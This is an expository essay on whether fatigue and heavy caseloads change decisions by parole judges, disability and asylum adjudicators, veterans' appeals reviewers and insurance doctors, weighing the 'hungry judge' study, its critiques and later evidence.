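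The number of cases already heard predicted refusals better than the number of minutes since the break. Danziger and colleagues took this as a hint that making decisions, rather than the passage of time, tired the judges, but the two measures rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate in these data. The researchers also acknowledged that they had not measured fatigue directly and couldn't tell whether food or rest made the difference.

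The study counts postponements as refusals because the prisoner stays in prison. By this count, judges refused 64% of requests. They ruled in the prisoner's favour on 36% of requests, refused 33% outright and postponed 31%, setting a date for another review about a month later on average.

### Prisoners without lawyers go last

Danziger and colleagues argued that the order of cases was as good as random. Judges decided when to take a break without knowing anything about the next case. The order depended, with rare exceptions, on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they couldn't follow the proceedings. However, lawyers' arrival times do not determine when the board hears prisoners who have no lawyer, and the original analysis did not adjust for whether a prisoner had one.

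Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard raised this objection in the same journal a few months later. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that boards try to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Within each session, prisoners without a lawyer usually go last, and they succeed 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with one. Some lawyers represent several prisoners and can choose which to present first, so they may begin with their strongest case.

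Suppose a parole board hears 12 cases in a session, first eight prisoners with lawyers and then four without. The judge never tires and decides every case on its merits. The success rate is 35% for the first eight cases and 15% for the last four. After the break, the board starts on cases from the next prison, again hearing prisoners with lawyers first, and the rate returns to 35%.

In this example the rate drops suddenly after the eighth case, whereas the real rate fell gradually. The number of prisoners with lawyers varies from session to session, so averaging over many sessions smooths out the drop. The last column of the table shows this average, assuming that equal numbers of sessions have six, eight and ten prisoners with lawyers.

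| Position in the session | Always eight prisoners with lawyers | Six, eight or ten prisoners with lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 35% | 35% |
| 7–8 | 35% | 28% |
| 9–10 | 15% | 22% |
| 11–12 | 15% | 15% |

However, lawyer order cannot explain the whole finding. If it were the only cause, the success rate at any position would be a weighted average of 35% and 15%, so it could fall by at most 20 percentage points. The observed rate fell by about 65 points.

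In their published reply, Danziger and colleagues said that the order of cases did not depend on the prison, and that lawyers with several clients were too rare to matter. They also reported that the decline remained when they added legal representation to their statistical model. Chatziathanasiou finds the reply inconclusive because Danziger and colleagues had data on the prison for only five of the 50 days and did not say how much the decline shrank once they accounted for lawyers. The reply therefore answers the claim that lawyers explain the whole decline, but they could still explain part of it.

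### Judges who avoid starting a long case before lunch

The psychologist Andreas Glöckner proposed an explanation that would work even if the cases came in random order. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who wants to stop on time may avoid starting a case that looks long. Short cases, which are mostly refusals, then fill the last minutes before a break.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, tested this with a computer simulation of a judge who makes no errors and never tires. He generated 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserved a favourable ruling. Those cases took 7.37 minutes on average and the others 5.21, as in the real data. The standard deviation was 2 minutes for both. Each session lasted up to an hour. If the next case would take the judge past the hour, she ended the session and heard that case first in the next one.

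The table shows how the remaining time affects which cases the judge can still hear. Glöckner gives the percentages of cases that fit into five minutes, and the other figures follow from the same assumptions.

| Minutes left | Favourable cases that fit | Unfavourable cases that fit | Favourable share of the cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% |
| 8 | 62% | 92% | 28% |
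| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% |

The same rule raises the success rate at the start of the next session. The case that doesn't fit is more likely to be a long one, which is another example of size-biased sampling. With these average times, the chance that it deserves a favourable ruling is about

(0.36 × 7.37) / (0.36 × 7.37 + 0.64 × 5.21) ≈ 44%

This matches the simulation, in which about 45% of rulings were favourable at the start of a session. The mechanism cannot produce the 65% that Danziger and colleagues found, because favourable rulings would have to take more than three times as long as refusals, and they took only 1.4 times as long.

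The explanation also requires judges to have some idea of how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that a clerk gave the judge the details only when the prisoner appeared. Chatziathanasiou replies that a thick file or a note from a clerk could be enough. Glöckner also simulated a judge who knows nothing about the next case and stops once the hour has passed. The decline disappeared, but a drop of about 15 points returned when he made neighbouring rulings slightly similar and left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done in their main graph. Leaving out the end of the session removes more favourable rulings than refusals, because long cases are the most likely to run past the hour.

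Glöckner concludes that time management could account for a drop of 15 to 45 points, depending on how much judges can foresee. He acknowledges that his explanation fits some details badly. The simulated rate changed mainly at the start and end of a session, whereas the real rate fell more smoothly. The real rate was also high first thing in the morning, which postponed cases could explain only if judges had held them over from an earlier day.

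### Combining the explanations

Lawyer order and time management may both have had an effect. To see how much they could explain together, we can assume that prisoners with lawyers succeed 43% of the time and those without 23%. These rates keep the 20-point gap that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported, and they average 36%, as in the original data, in a session of eight prisoners with lawyers and four without. Their own figures of 35% and 15% cannot produce an average that high. We also assume that the judge follows Glöckner's rule. The last column shows the success rate with five minutes left.

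| | First case | Near the end of the session |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer order alone | 43% | 23% |
| Time management alone | 44% | 13% |
| Both | 52% | 7% |
| Original study | About 65% | Almost 0% |

Together, the two explanations nearly account for the low success rate at the end of a session, but they leave at least 13 percentage points of the rate at the start unexplained. Even this overstates how much they explain, because they partly conflict. If prisoners without lawyers go last, a long case that the judge puts off will usually be one of theirs, so it will raise the success rate after the break by less.

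Some of the remaining gap could come from lawyers presenting their strongest client first, or from other differences between early and late cases that the files don't record. Fatigue could also contribute, but its effect doesn't have to be anywhere near 65 percentage points.

### Why the size of the drop raises doubts

Some critics reject the fatigue explanation because the effect is so large. Glöckner calculates that a fall in favourable rulings from 65% to 5% corresponds to d = 1.96, or almost two standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen case from the start of a session would get a more favourable hearing than one from the end about 92% of the time. By contrast, laboratory studies of ego depletion found effects close to zero.

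The psychologist Daniel Lakens, whom Chatziathanasiou quotes, dismisses the study on these grounds. If hunger affected people's minds this strongly, he argues, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45". Surgeons, drivers and teachers would perform far worse before lunch, and people would have noticed long ago without a study.

This is a good reason to doubt that fatigue caused the whole drop, but fatigue could still have caused a small part of it even if most of the drop is artificial.

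The drop from 65% to almost nothing is also between the two extremes of a session, and few sessions were long enough to reach the last positions. Danziger and colleagues separately compared the first three cases with the last three. Among men with a rehabilitation programme and no previous imprisonment, judges granted between 52% and 63% of requests in the first three positions and between 9% and 27% in the last three, depending on how long the men had served. A fall from 60% to 20% corresponds to a d of about 1.0, which is half the size of the headline effect but far larger than any effect in the replications of ego depletion.

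### Whether granting parole wears judges out

In *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019) accepted that the order of cases was random and asked whether the rulings fit the depletion explanation. If granting a request takes more mental effort than refusing one, a judge who has just granted parole should be more depleted, and so less likely to grant the next request.

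In the original data, the reverse was true. Each additional case in a session reduced the odds of a favourable ruling by about a third, but each earlier favourable ruling in the session raised them by about 43%. If a prisoner at the start of a session has a 65% chance of a favourable ruling, then in this model a similar prisoner who comes next has a 64% chance if the judge granted the first request and a 55% chance if the judge refused it.

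Danziger and colleagues had found the same tendency. They included the share of requests already granted that day in their analysis to check whether judges had a quota of favourable rulings. A judge filling a quota should have become stricter after granting many requests, but the judges became more lenient. The researchers correctly concluded that a quota did not explain the decline, but did not discuss what the result meant for their own theory.

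Judges may differ in how their rulings change over a session. If so, a model that treats all judges alike can create an apparent link between one ruling and the next. When Daljord and colleagues analysed each judge separately, the link became weaker on average. It was clearly positive for two judges and uncertain for the other six. Only one judge showed all three patterns that the theory predicts: a decline within sessions, a recovery after breaks and fewer favourable rulings after earlier favourable ones. The estimate for that judge was imprecise.

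The results count against the theory that granting parole drains a judge and refusing it saves effort. As Daljord and colleagues acknowledge, they don't exclude a more general tiredness that builds up whatever the judge decides. But runs of favourable rulings would also be likely if the cases were not heard in random order. When a board hears prisoners with lawyers first, a prisoner heard soon after a favourable ruling probably has a lawyer too.

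### New records from the same parole system

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), two of whom co-wrote the original study, returned to the same parole system with newly collected files. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* analysed 804 rulings on new parole requests from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. The success rate again fell over a session, but only from about 60% to around 30%. After adjusting for the prisoner's record, the judge and other factors, they estimated that each step later in the session reduced the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, or 14 points over ten cases. The original study showed a drop of about 65 points over sessions of 10 to 13 cases.

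Meier and colleagues suggest that the drop is smaller partly because they kept the cases at the end of each session. Another reason may be that their analysis leaves out postponements, which the original study counted as refusals. They found that postponements also became more common as a session went on. If the same was true in the original data, part of the decline came from decisions that judges put off, perhaps because time was short or papers were missing. Without postponements, the original success rate would have been 52% overall, close to the 58% in the new sample.

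The new files record whether each prisoner had a lawyer, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of hearing more prisoners with lawyers early in a session. Lawyers were present 17 percentage points more often in the first three cases of a session than in later ones. Prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole than otherwise similar prisoners without one. Multiplying these two figures suggests that the difference in lawyers' presence created a gap in parole rates of only about three points between the first three cases and the rest. Meier and colleagues also found the decline in parole rates when they analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately.

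They found little support for Glöckner's explanation either. If judges save long cases until after the break, cases at the start of a session should be longer than those at the end, but they were not noticeably longer. The decline also shrank but remained when they left out the first three or the last three cases of each session. According to Glöckner's simulations, it should have almost disappeared.

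These checks make it likely that the success rate fell over a session for reasons beyond lawyers and time management, but they don't show that fatigue was the reason. Accounts of how the order of cases was set also conflict. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service set it at random. According to the 2011 paper, it depended on when lawyers arrived, while people interviewed by Weinshall-Margel and Shapard said that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. A random order would hardly ever put so many more lawyers in the first three positions, because the 17-point difference is more than four times its standard error.

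If the order of cases was not random with respect to lawyers, it may not have been random in other ways. For example, Meier and colleagues had no record of whether prisoners faced further charges or how convincing their rehabilitation plans were. But 11 of the 12 characteristics they examined did not vary significantly with position in the order. They calculate that hidden differences between early and late cases would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole decline. That is reassuring if the files contain most of what influences a judge, but the files do not include what people said at the hearings.

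### Whether the late refusals were mistakes

Danziger and colleagues recorded whether the judge accepted or rejected each request, but not whether the ruling was correct. Even if fatigue caused the entire decline, the study could not show that judges decided worse at the end of a session. The early rulings might have been too lenient and the later ones about right, or the later ones might have been too strict.

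In parole decisions, a miss is releasing a prisoner who goes on to reoffend, and a false alarm is refusing parole to one who would not have reoffended. Judges who only became stricter over a session would make fewer misses and more false alarms.

The new records include whether each prisoner was back in prison by 2013. About 42% were, and the share rose by about one percentage point with each later position in a session. Meier and colleagues interpret this as evidence that refusing parole makes prisoners more likely to reoffend. They argue that because the order was largely arbitrary, prisoners at the end of a session were no more dangerous than those at the start, and differed only in spending longer in prison. If they are right, many of the late refusals were mistakes.

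The same trend would appear if boards tended to hear riskier prisoners later. Judges would then be right to refuse parole to more of them, and more of them would reoffend whatever the judges decided. Having a lawyer cannot explain the difference in risk, because it had almost no relation to reoffending, but unrecorded differences between prisoners could.

The size of the estimate is a reason to take this possibility seriously. It implies that parole reduced the chance of returning to prison by 64 percentage points among prisoners whose release depended on their place in the order. Parole usually removes a third of a sentence, or about five months of the median 14-month sentence, and it is hard to believe that five months in prison make that much difference. In a direct comparison, 37% of paroled prisoners returned to prison, compared with 50% of those who served their full term, a gap of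 only 13 points. This comparison has its own bias, because judges try to release the prisoners with the best prospects.

The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points to more than 100. The data are consistent with a modest benefit of early release, either alone or combined with riskier prisoners appearing later in the session. It is therefore unclear from the records whether judges' accuracy changed.

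A more direct test would compare the reoffending rates of prisoners released early in a session with those of prisoners released late. If the cases were alike and judges only became stricter, the late group should reoffend less, because only the most promising prisoners would have met the higher standard. If judges became worse at telling good risks from bad ones, that difference should shrink or disappear.

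### Asylum hearings and fasting judges

Studies of other courts do not show a general tendency for judges to become harsher as they hear more cases or go without food. Meier and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Ori Plonsky and colleagues of asylum judges, who decided up to five cases a day. These judges were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants, the opposite of the parole pattern. Five cases may be too few to tire anyone, so the study is weak evidence about long sessions, but it shows that approval rates can rise as well as fall over a day.

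The order of rulings can also influence judges for reasons unrelated to tiredness. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found in 2016 that asylum judges were less likely to grant a request after granting the previous one. They attributed this to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar outcomes makes a different one more likely. Loan officers and baseball umpires showed the same tendency. In the parole data, by contrast, favourable rulings tended to follow one another, so neither pattern seems to hold for all sequences of decisions.

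The most direct evidence on hunger comes from courts in Pakistan and India. Sultan Mehmood, Avner Seror and Daniel Chen reported in 2023 on about half a million criminal cases and 10,000 judges. They used differences in the length of the daily Ramadan fast, which lasts from dawn to sunset and so varies with the season and the court's latitude. Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the fasts were longer. Appeals and reversals also became less common, so there is no sign that the additional acquittals were careless.

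Ramadan is a poor test of hunger alone because it is also a month of prayer and charity, which may make judges more merciful. Judges who choose to fast for religious reasons may also feel differently from those whose lunch is late. Still, if hunger alone made judges as harsh as the popular version of the parole study suggests, fasting all day should have led to fewer acquittals.

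## Caseload targets in benefits and claims decisions

Managers at benefits agencies often set targets for how many cases a reviewer should finish. The best-documented example is the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which since 2007 has expected each of its disability judges to issue 500 to 700 decisions a year. Critics blame this target for wrong decisions. There is good evidence that some very fast judges decided badly, but it is much harder to show that the target was the cause.

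### From a claim to a hearing

An American adult qualifies for disability benefits if a medical condition prevents substantial paid work and either has lasted at least a year or is likely to last that long or end in death. A local Social Security Administration (SSA) office first checks non-medical requirements such as work history. A state agency then collects the medical records, and an examiner there decides the claim, usually with a medical consultant. A claimant who is refused can ask a different examiner to reconsider and, if refused again, can request a hearing before an administrative law judge. These judges are SSA employees, but the law protects their independence in individual cases.

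The judge reads the file, usually holds a hearing, and may question medical and job-market experts. A staff writer drafts the decision, which the judge edits and signs. A claimant who loses again can go to SSA's Appeals Council and then to a federal court.

The target of 500 to 700 decisions a year amounts to 2 to 2.8 per day, based on about 250 working days in the American federal year. A judge who takes five weeks off works about 1,800 hours, which leaves 3.6 hours per case at the low end of the target and 2.6 at the high end. Dismissals, such as when a claimant fails to appear, also count toward the target. They are usually quick, which leaves somewhat more time for the other cases. A case that needs a second hearing still counts only once.

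The target has stayed the same while the files have grown. *Social Security Disability* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, gives an average of 166 pages per file in 2008 and 940 in 2020. If the hearing, the instructions to the writer and the editing took an hour and a half per case, a judge who decided 500 cases a year would have had about 45 seconds to read each page in 2008 and 8 seconds in 2020.

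Judges told GAO that they cannot safely skim, because a few sentences among hundreds of pages of medical notes may decide the case. Still, judges don't need to read every page with equal care, and some pages are duplicates. In 2020, SSA began using software to find the duplicates.

### Where the number came from

SSA officials told GAO that the agency chose the figure in 2007 after looking at past output and consulting some regional managers. It kept no record of the data or the reasoning. The officials said most judges were already issuing at least 500 decisions a year, but GAO found that only 34% did so in 2005, 41% in 2006 and 43% in 2007.

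These percentages include judges who worked part of the year or had management duties. In later years, between 55% and 73% of judges were available for hearings full time all year. If the same was true in 2007, and nearly everyone who reached 500 was in that group, then 59% to 78% of full-time judges reached it. The officials may therefore have been right about full-time judges, but past output doesn't show how long a sound decision takes.

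Nobody has reliably measured how long Social Security judges need to decide a case. In 2014 a committee of the US House of Representatives asked the Social Security Administration (SSA) to commission an independent study of the question and to suspend its caseload target until the study was finished. SSA declined to do either. The judges' union paid for its own study, but only 31 judges took part, and the union's later leaders told the Government Accountability Office they couldn't vouch for the results. The Board of Veterans' Appeals and the Department of Labor avoid the problem by setting goals for the whole organisation rather than for individual judges.

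GAO also surveyed judges at six SSA hearing offices. Of the 54 who replied, 47 said the target was too high, and 44 said the size of the files greatly affected whether they could meet it. Nineteen said that working unpaid hours or giving up leave greatly affected whether they met it. Some judges were apparently meeting the target by working longer, so their time per case may have fallen less than the target implies. The six offices don't represent the whole country, and judges have an interest in a lower target.

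The share of full-time judges who met the target fell from 81% in 2019 to 18% in 2020. Before the fall, SSA had hired almost 700 decision writers in 2018 and 2019, which helped judges finish more cases, and had tightened its oversight. Then the pandemic closed the hearing offices, a quarter of claimants declined a hearing by telephone, and SSA stopped dismissing the cases of claimants who failed to appear. Because the share can change this much without judges becoming slower, it is a poor guide to whether the target is reasonable.

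### A dormant target and a growing queue

For some years SSA enforced the target mainly through its rules on remote work. Judges who scheduled fewer than 50 hearings a month on average could lose permission to work from home. A new agreement with the union ended this condition in October 2022. SSA also agreed to limit how many cases with very large files it could schedule for one judge on the same day.

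GAO reports that by August 2024 most judges were missing the target because too few cases were ready for hearing, and that SSA was not holding them to it. Officials still considered the target of 500 to 700 reasonable, saw no need to reassess it and said it could matter again if the workload grew.

The workload has since grown, according to SSA's *Caseload Analysis Report* (2026).

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
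|---|---|---|
| Judges on duty | 990 | 922 |
| Decisions per available judge per working day | 1.56 | 2.06 |
| Cases waiting at the end of the month | 295,148 | 362,272 |
| Cases waiting per judge on duty | 298 | 393 |

A rate of 2.06 decisions a day comes to 515 over a year of 250 working days, so the average judge is again working fast enough to meet the target. The October figure may be unusually low because of that autumn's government shutdown, but output had reached 2.00 a day by February and has stayed close to that since. The monthly figures don't measure accuracy.

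### The audit of 44 fast judges

Critics most often cite the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014). At the request of two congressional chairmen, the auditors looked for judges who had decided at least 700 cases and awarded benefits in at least 85% of them, in any two years from 2007 to 2013. They found 44, about 4% of all judges. One had awarded benefits 10,674 times in seven years, or about 1,525 times a year. If the judge worked 1,800 hours a year, that left about 70 minutes per award, and less time per case if the judge also denied claims.

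The auditors drew a random sample of 275 awards by these judges and questioned 216 of them. They asked SSA's quality reviewers what action the reviewers would have taken on those 216 awards if they had checked them before payment. The auditors estimated from the answers that 38 of the 275 awards, or 14%, should not have been made.

| Result of the two reviews | Awards | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
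| Auditors found the award properly decided | 31 | 0 |
| Auditors questioned it, quality reviewers upheld it | 88 | 0 |
| Quality reviewers would have refused the claim | 5 | 5 |
| Quality reviewers would have sent it back to the judge | 108 | 29 |
| Quality reviewers would have made another change | 15 | 0 |
| Records missing | 28 | 4 |
| Total | 275 | 38 |

Only five of the 38 are awards that a reviewer would have refused outright. The auditors assumed another 29 from the outcomes of earlier cases sent back to these judges, and four from files with missing records. The clear errors would be about 2% of the sample if none of the cases sent back had ended in refusal, and 41% if all of them had. The auditors nevertheless applied their estimate to all roughly 180,000 awards by the 44 judges, and arrived at 24,900 wrongful awards costing more than $2 billion.

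Even a precise error rate would not show the effect of caseload, because the auditors chose the judges partly for their high award rates. If 60 of every 100 claimants qualify for benefits, a judge who approves 85 must approve at least 25 who don't qualify, so at least 29% of her awards are wrong whether she decides 300 cases a year or 900.

The auditors also had no comparison group. They did not examine awards by judges who had equally high award rates but decided fewer cases, or by fast judges with ordinary award rates. Because they sampled only awards, they could not find claimants whom hurried judges had wrongly refused.

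A more informative audit would sample both awards and refusals from fast and slow judges in the same office, and have reviewers reread them without knowing who decided them. It would still have to account for the possibility that careless judges choose to work fast.

### Whether paying a claim is quicker than refusing it

Many judges argue that the target pushes them towards paying claims, because an award takes less work than a refusal. A claimant who loses can appeal, so the judge must explain a refusal in enough detail for it to hold up on appeal. Judges can also award benefits based on the written record, without a hearing.

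The legal test gives this argument some support. A judge asks, in order, whether the claimant is working, has a severe condition, has a condition on SSA's official list, can do their old job, and can do any other job. A claimant whose condition is on the list wins at the third step, so the judge doesn't have to consider what jobs they can do. To refuse a claimant with a severe condition, the judge normally has to go on to the fourth or fifth step. But which outcome is quicker depends on the case. A claimant who is still working loses at the first step, and some claimants win only at the fifth, after the judge has gone through the whole test.

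Staff writers draft most decisions, so they write much of the extra explanation in a refusal, although judges say they can spend hours correcting a poor draft. Awards without a hearing don't seem to matter much for the target. Only two of the 54 judges in the GAO survey said that claimants' requests for such awards greatly affected whether they met the target.

The judges' union sued the Social Security Administration over the target in 2013, arguing that it interfered with judges' independence. A federal appeals court in Chicago dismissed the case in 2015 because it treated the target as a matter of working conditions, which federal employees must pursue by other routes. The ruling did not settle whether the target led judges to pay more claims.

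SSA has said since the 2007 memo that introduced the target that judges must not award or refuse a claim merely to reach it. The record of the fastest judges partly supports the agency. SSA began to monitor judges with unusual figures, review some of their awards before payment and give some of them fewer cases. The auditors found that the number of such judges and the share of their awards with problems both fell in later years, while the target stayed the same. A target of 500 to 700 therefore doesn't inevitably produce judges who pay nearly everyone. It could still have a smaller effect on many ordinary judges, which an audit of the most extreme 4% would miss.

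SSA could use its own records to test whether the target leads judges to pay doubtful claims. The target covers a fiscal year that ends on 30 September. If it has this effect, judges who are a little short of 500 decisions in September should award benefits more often than they did in the spring, while judges who have already passed 500 should show no such rise.

### When the result depends on the judge

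Judges differ in how often they award benefits. Chronicle Legal's *Social Security Hearing System Dashboard*, a commercial website that uses official data, puts the national approval rate at 57.6% for the year to July 2026. But 281 judges approved fewer than 50% of claims, 511 approved between 50% and 70%, and 208 approved more than 70%.

Chance alone would produce a much smaller spread in approval rates. If all 1,000 judges were equally likely to approve a case and each decided about 425 cases, the average on the website, only about one judge would approve less than 50% and practically none would approve more than 70%. Some of the spread comes from differences between regions, since claimants in one city may be sicker or have better medical records than those in another. But SSA generally assigns cases within an office at random, so large differences between colleagues must come mainly from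 the judges.

Economists have used this kind of assignment to study how benefits affect people's lives. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (2013), Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand compared claimants whose files had gone, much as if by chance, to stricter or more lenient state examiners. They estimated that the result depended on the examiner for 23% of applicants, and that employment in this group would have been 28 percentage points higher without benefits. In *The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply* (2014), Eric French and Jae Song made the same comparison with hearing judges and found a similar effect on work.

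These studies are strong evidence that the same claim can succeed with one reviewer and fail with another, but they were not designed to measure the effect of caseload. Random assignment gives fast and slow judges similar claims, but the judges may differ in more than speed. A judge who decides 700 cases a year may also be more experienced, more lenient or simply better than one who decides 400. The case counts can also mislead. An office manager who hears cases half the week looks like a slow judge because the counts, as SSA warns in its *ALJ Disposition Data FY 2025*, don't account for how much of each judge's time is spent deciding cases.

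To isolate the effect of caseload, researchers would need to follow the same judges as their caseloads change when colleagues retire, as the patent studies followed examiners through promotions.

### Accuracy, consistency and reversal

Accuracy, consistency and the reversal rate measure different things, though people who argue about decision quality often treat them as the same. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. Consistency is how often two reviewers would decide the same case the same way. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that a higher body overturns or sends back.

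The table below shows how much the three can differ. It describes three hypothetical offices where 60 of every 100 claimants deserve benefits. Judges in the second office are right 85% of the time, whether or not the claimant deserves benefits, and their mistakes are independent of one another. All losing claimants appeal, and the appeal court is always right.

| Office | Accuracy | Two judges agree | Refusals overturned |
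|---|---|---|---|
| Pays every claim | 60% | 100% | None to overturn |
| Weighs each claim and is right 85% of the time | 85% | 75% | 21% |
| Refuses every claim | 40% | 100% | 60% |

The most accurate office is the least consistent, and the office that pays every claimant has no reversals. Actual reversal rates are even harder to interpret, because many claimants who are denied don't appeal.

A heavier caseload could affect consistency, reversals and accuracy differently. If hurried judges all paid any claim that looked plausible, they might become more consistent and have fewer decisions reversed while making more mistakes. If each took different shortcuts, consistency would fall too. The people who check decisions also disagreed with each other in the audit of the 44 judges, where SSA's quality reviewers upheld 88 (41%) of the 216 awards that the auditors had questioned.

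### A second check on veterans' appeals

Ho and colleagues found that random quality reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. The study's random design was far stronger than an audit of selected judges, but it tested an additional check on finished drafts, not a lighter caseload. The reason the reviews had so little effect matters to agencies that want to raise output and might hope that such a check will catch the extra mistakes.

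The Board reported an accuracy rate of between 91% and 95% for more than a decade, which means that its reviewers found errors in only 5% to 9% of drafts. If judges had fully corrected every one of these errors, the share of appealed decisions sent back by the court would have fallen by only 5 to 9 percentage points, assuming that the court would otherwise have sent all those decisions back and that appealed decisions contained as many such errors as the rest. Yet the court sent back nearly three quarters of the appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed as free of error, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*.

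Ho and colleagues argue from internal records that the weakness was probably deliberate. The review that was supposed to correct errors also produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, so stricter reviewers would have made the Board look worse. David Ames, a co-author of the study who had been in charge of the reviews, says that they wasted some of the Board's best attorneys on "an essentially arbitrary number".

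*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, a companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, traces similar programmes at three agencies, all of which struggled to balance the number of decisions against their quality. It concludes that the Board used its reviews largely to reassure Congress and other overseers. GAO reports that in December 2024 the Board began to call its figure a "quality assurance rate" instead of an "accuracy rate". The new name is more modest and closer to what the reviewers measured.

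Their experience is therefore weak evidence against second checks in general, since a reviewer who looked for every error the court would object to might have done much better. It is stronger evidence against relying on an agency's own accuracy rate when output rises. In 2017 about 100 of the Board's attorneys told congressional committees that they had lost confidence in its management, partly because of higher production quotas. The Board greatly increased its output the next year and still reported 94% accuracy, but its measure had already missed many of the court's objections and would probably have missed any new ones too.

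Counts of complaints, by contrast, can rise even if accuracy doesn't change. NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* describes veterans who received wrong decisions during a later drive to clear claims at an earlier stage of the system, and reports that the number of pending requests for a second review has doubled since President Trump took office. The individual mistakes may be serious, but the number of requests rises with output, like the error counts in radiology, and pending requests also pile up when reviewers are slow to answer them.

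### Asylum decisions during a backlog drive

In December 2022 the British government promised to clear about 92,000 older asylum claims by the end of 2023. The Home Office, the ministry that decides these claims, increased its number of decision-makers to about 2,500 and made several times as many decisions in 2023 as in 2022. It checks a sample of decisions against its own standards, and the share that met them fell from a little over 70% in the financial year 2022–23 to just over half in 2023–24.

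A fall of about 20 points is hard to dismiss, especially since the Home Office had no reason to make its own figures look bad. But new recruits made some of the extra decisions, so inexperience could account for much of the fall. The Home Office also replaced some interviews with questionnaires and shortened others, so even decision-makers with plenty of time would have had less evidence to work with.

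The checks measure how well officials handled and explained a case as well as what they decided, so a correct grant of asylum can fail because it was badly explained. The scores are good evidence that the drive as a whole lowered the standard of the work, but they don't show how much of the fall came from asking each person to decide more cases, or how many refugees the Home Office wrongly refused.

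### Insurance claims refused in bulk

The shortest documented time per case comes from private health insurance. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica reported on internal records from Cigna, a large American insurer. Cigna's software checked whether the test or treatment in each claim was on the company's list of those acceptable for the diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off refusals in large batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, averaging 1.2 seconds on each.

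Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for common, fairly cheap procedures and doesn't prevent anyone from receiving care, because the review takes place after treatment. But the patient may still have to pay the bill, and nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, the average time spent on each claim. If some doctors spent much longer on a few difficult claims, the other claims received even less time.

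In effect, the software made these decisions and the doctors signed them. The accuracy of the decisions therefore depended on how good the list was, and halving the number of claims each doctor signed would not have improved it unless the doctors also opened the files. The 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that the doctors did not review most claims individually, but it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

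Appeal figures would not show how many refusals were wrong. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal a refusal of this kind. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would lead to 15,000 appeals. If a fifth of the refusals were wrong, at least 45,000 of the 60,000 mistakes would never be appealed.

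## Which decision overloaded reviewers fall back on

Patent examiners who are short of time grant more applications, and some disability judges say that their target pushes them towards awards. Cigna's doctors, by contrast, signed refusals in bulk. There is therefore no general rule that overloaded reviewers approve more or refuse more. They may move towards whichever decision takes the least effort, since all of these shortcuts save work.

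### From effort to default decisions

The argument has two premises:

1. The decisions open to a reviewer take different amounts of work to make or to defend.
2. A heavier load raises the price of effort, because each minute spent on one case is taken from a longer queue of others.

It follows that a heavier load shifts decisions towards the one that takes the least work.

Suppose one decision takes a reviewer e minutes longer than the other, and she values each minute at λ. She chooses the slower decision only if she expects it to be better by more than λ × e. When her queue grows, λ rises and she needs stronger evidence to choose the slower decision, so her decision threshold moves even if her sensitivity stays the same. Her sensitivity may also fall because she gathers less evidence. If both decisions take the same time, e is zero and workload should favour neither.

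| Reviewer | Easier decision | Why the alternative takes more work | Expected effect of load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiner | Grant the patent | A refusal needs a written reason | More approvals |
| Parole judge | Refuse the request | Favourable rulings take longer | More refusals |
| Appeals judge | Let the earlier ruling stand | A reversal needs a researched opinion | Fewer reversals |
| Emergency physician | Order standard tests and admit the patient | Choosing a specific test, or sending someone home safely, takes more thought | More tests and admissions |
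| Doctor who sees a drug warning | Override it | Changing the prescription means finding another treatment | More overrides |

If this argument is right, reviewers' decisions should shift even in the first hour of work when that hour is busy, and return to normal once the queue clears. Unlike decision fatigue, this explanation doesn't depend on earlier decisions using up a store of self-control.

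The argument would be wrong if load pushed reviewers towards the harder decision, or pushed them just as strongly towards one decision when both took equal work. As with decision fatigue, researchers have to name the easier decision in advance. The phrase "to make or to defend" is a weak point because a decision can be hard to make but easy to defend, so a researcher could pick whichever sense of "easier" fits the results.

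The second premise can also fail. A reviewer who can work late or let the queue grow doesn't have to take shortcuts.

### Busy emergency physicians order more standard tests

Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, studied 76,001 adult visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, over two years. They first predicted how much work each patient would need, using information available before a physician took over, such as the main complaint, vital signs and the nurse's urgency score. They didn't use the work physicians did, because load itself might change how much they did.

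A physician's load at any moment is the sum of these predictions for all the other patients she has dealt with in the previous 90 minutes. About 86% of the variation in load comes from the number of patients, and the rest from how demanding they are.

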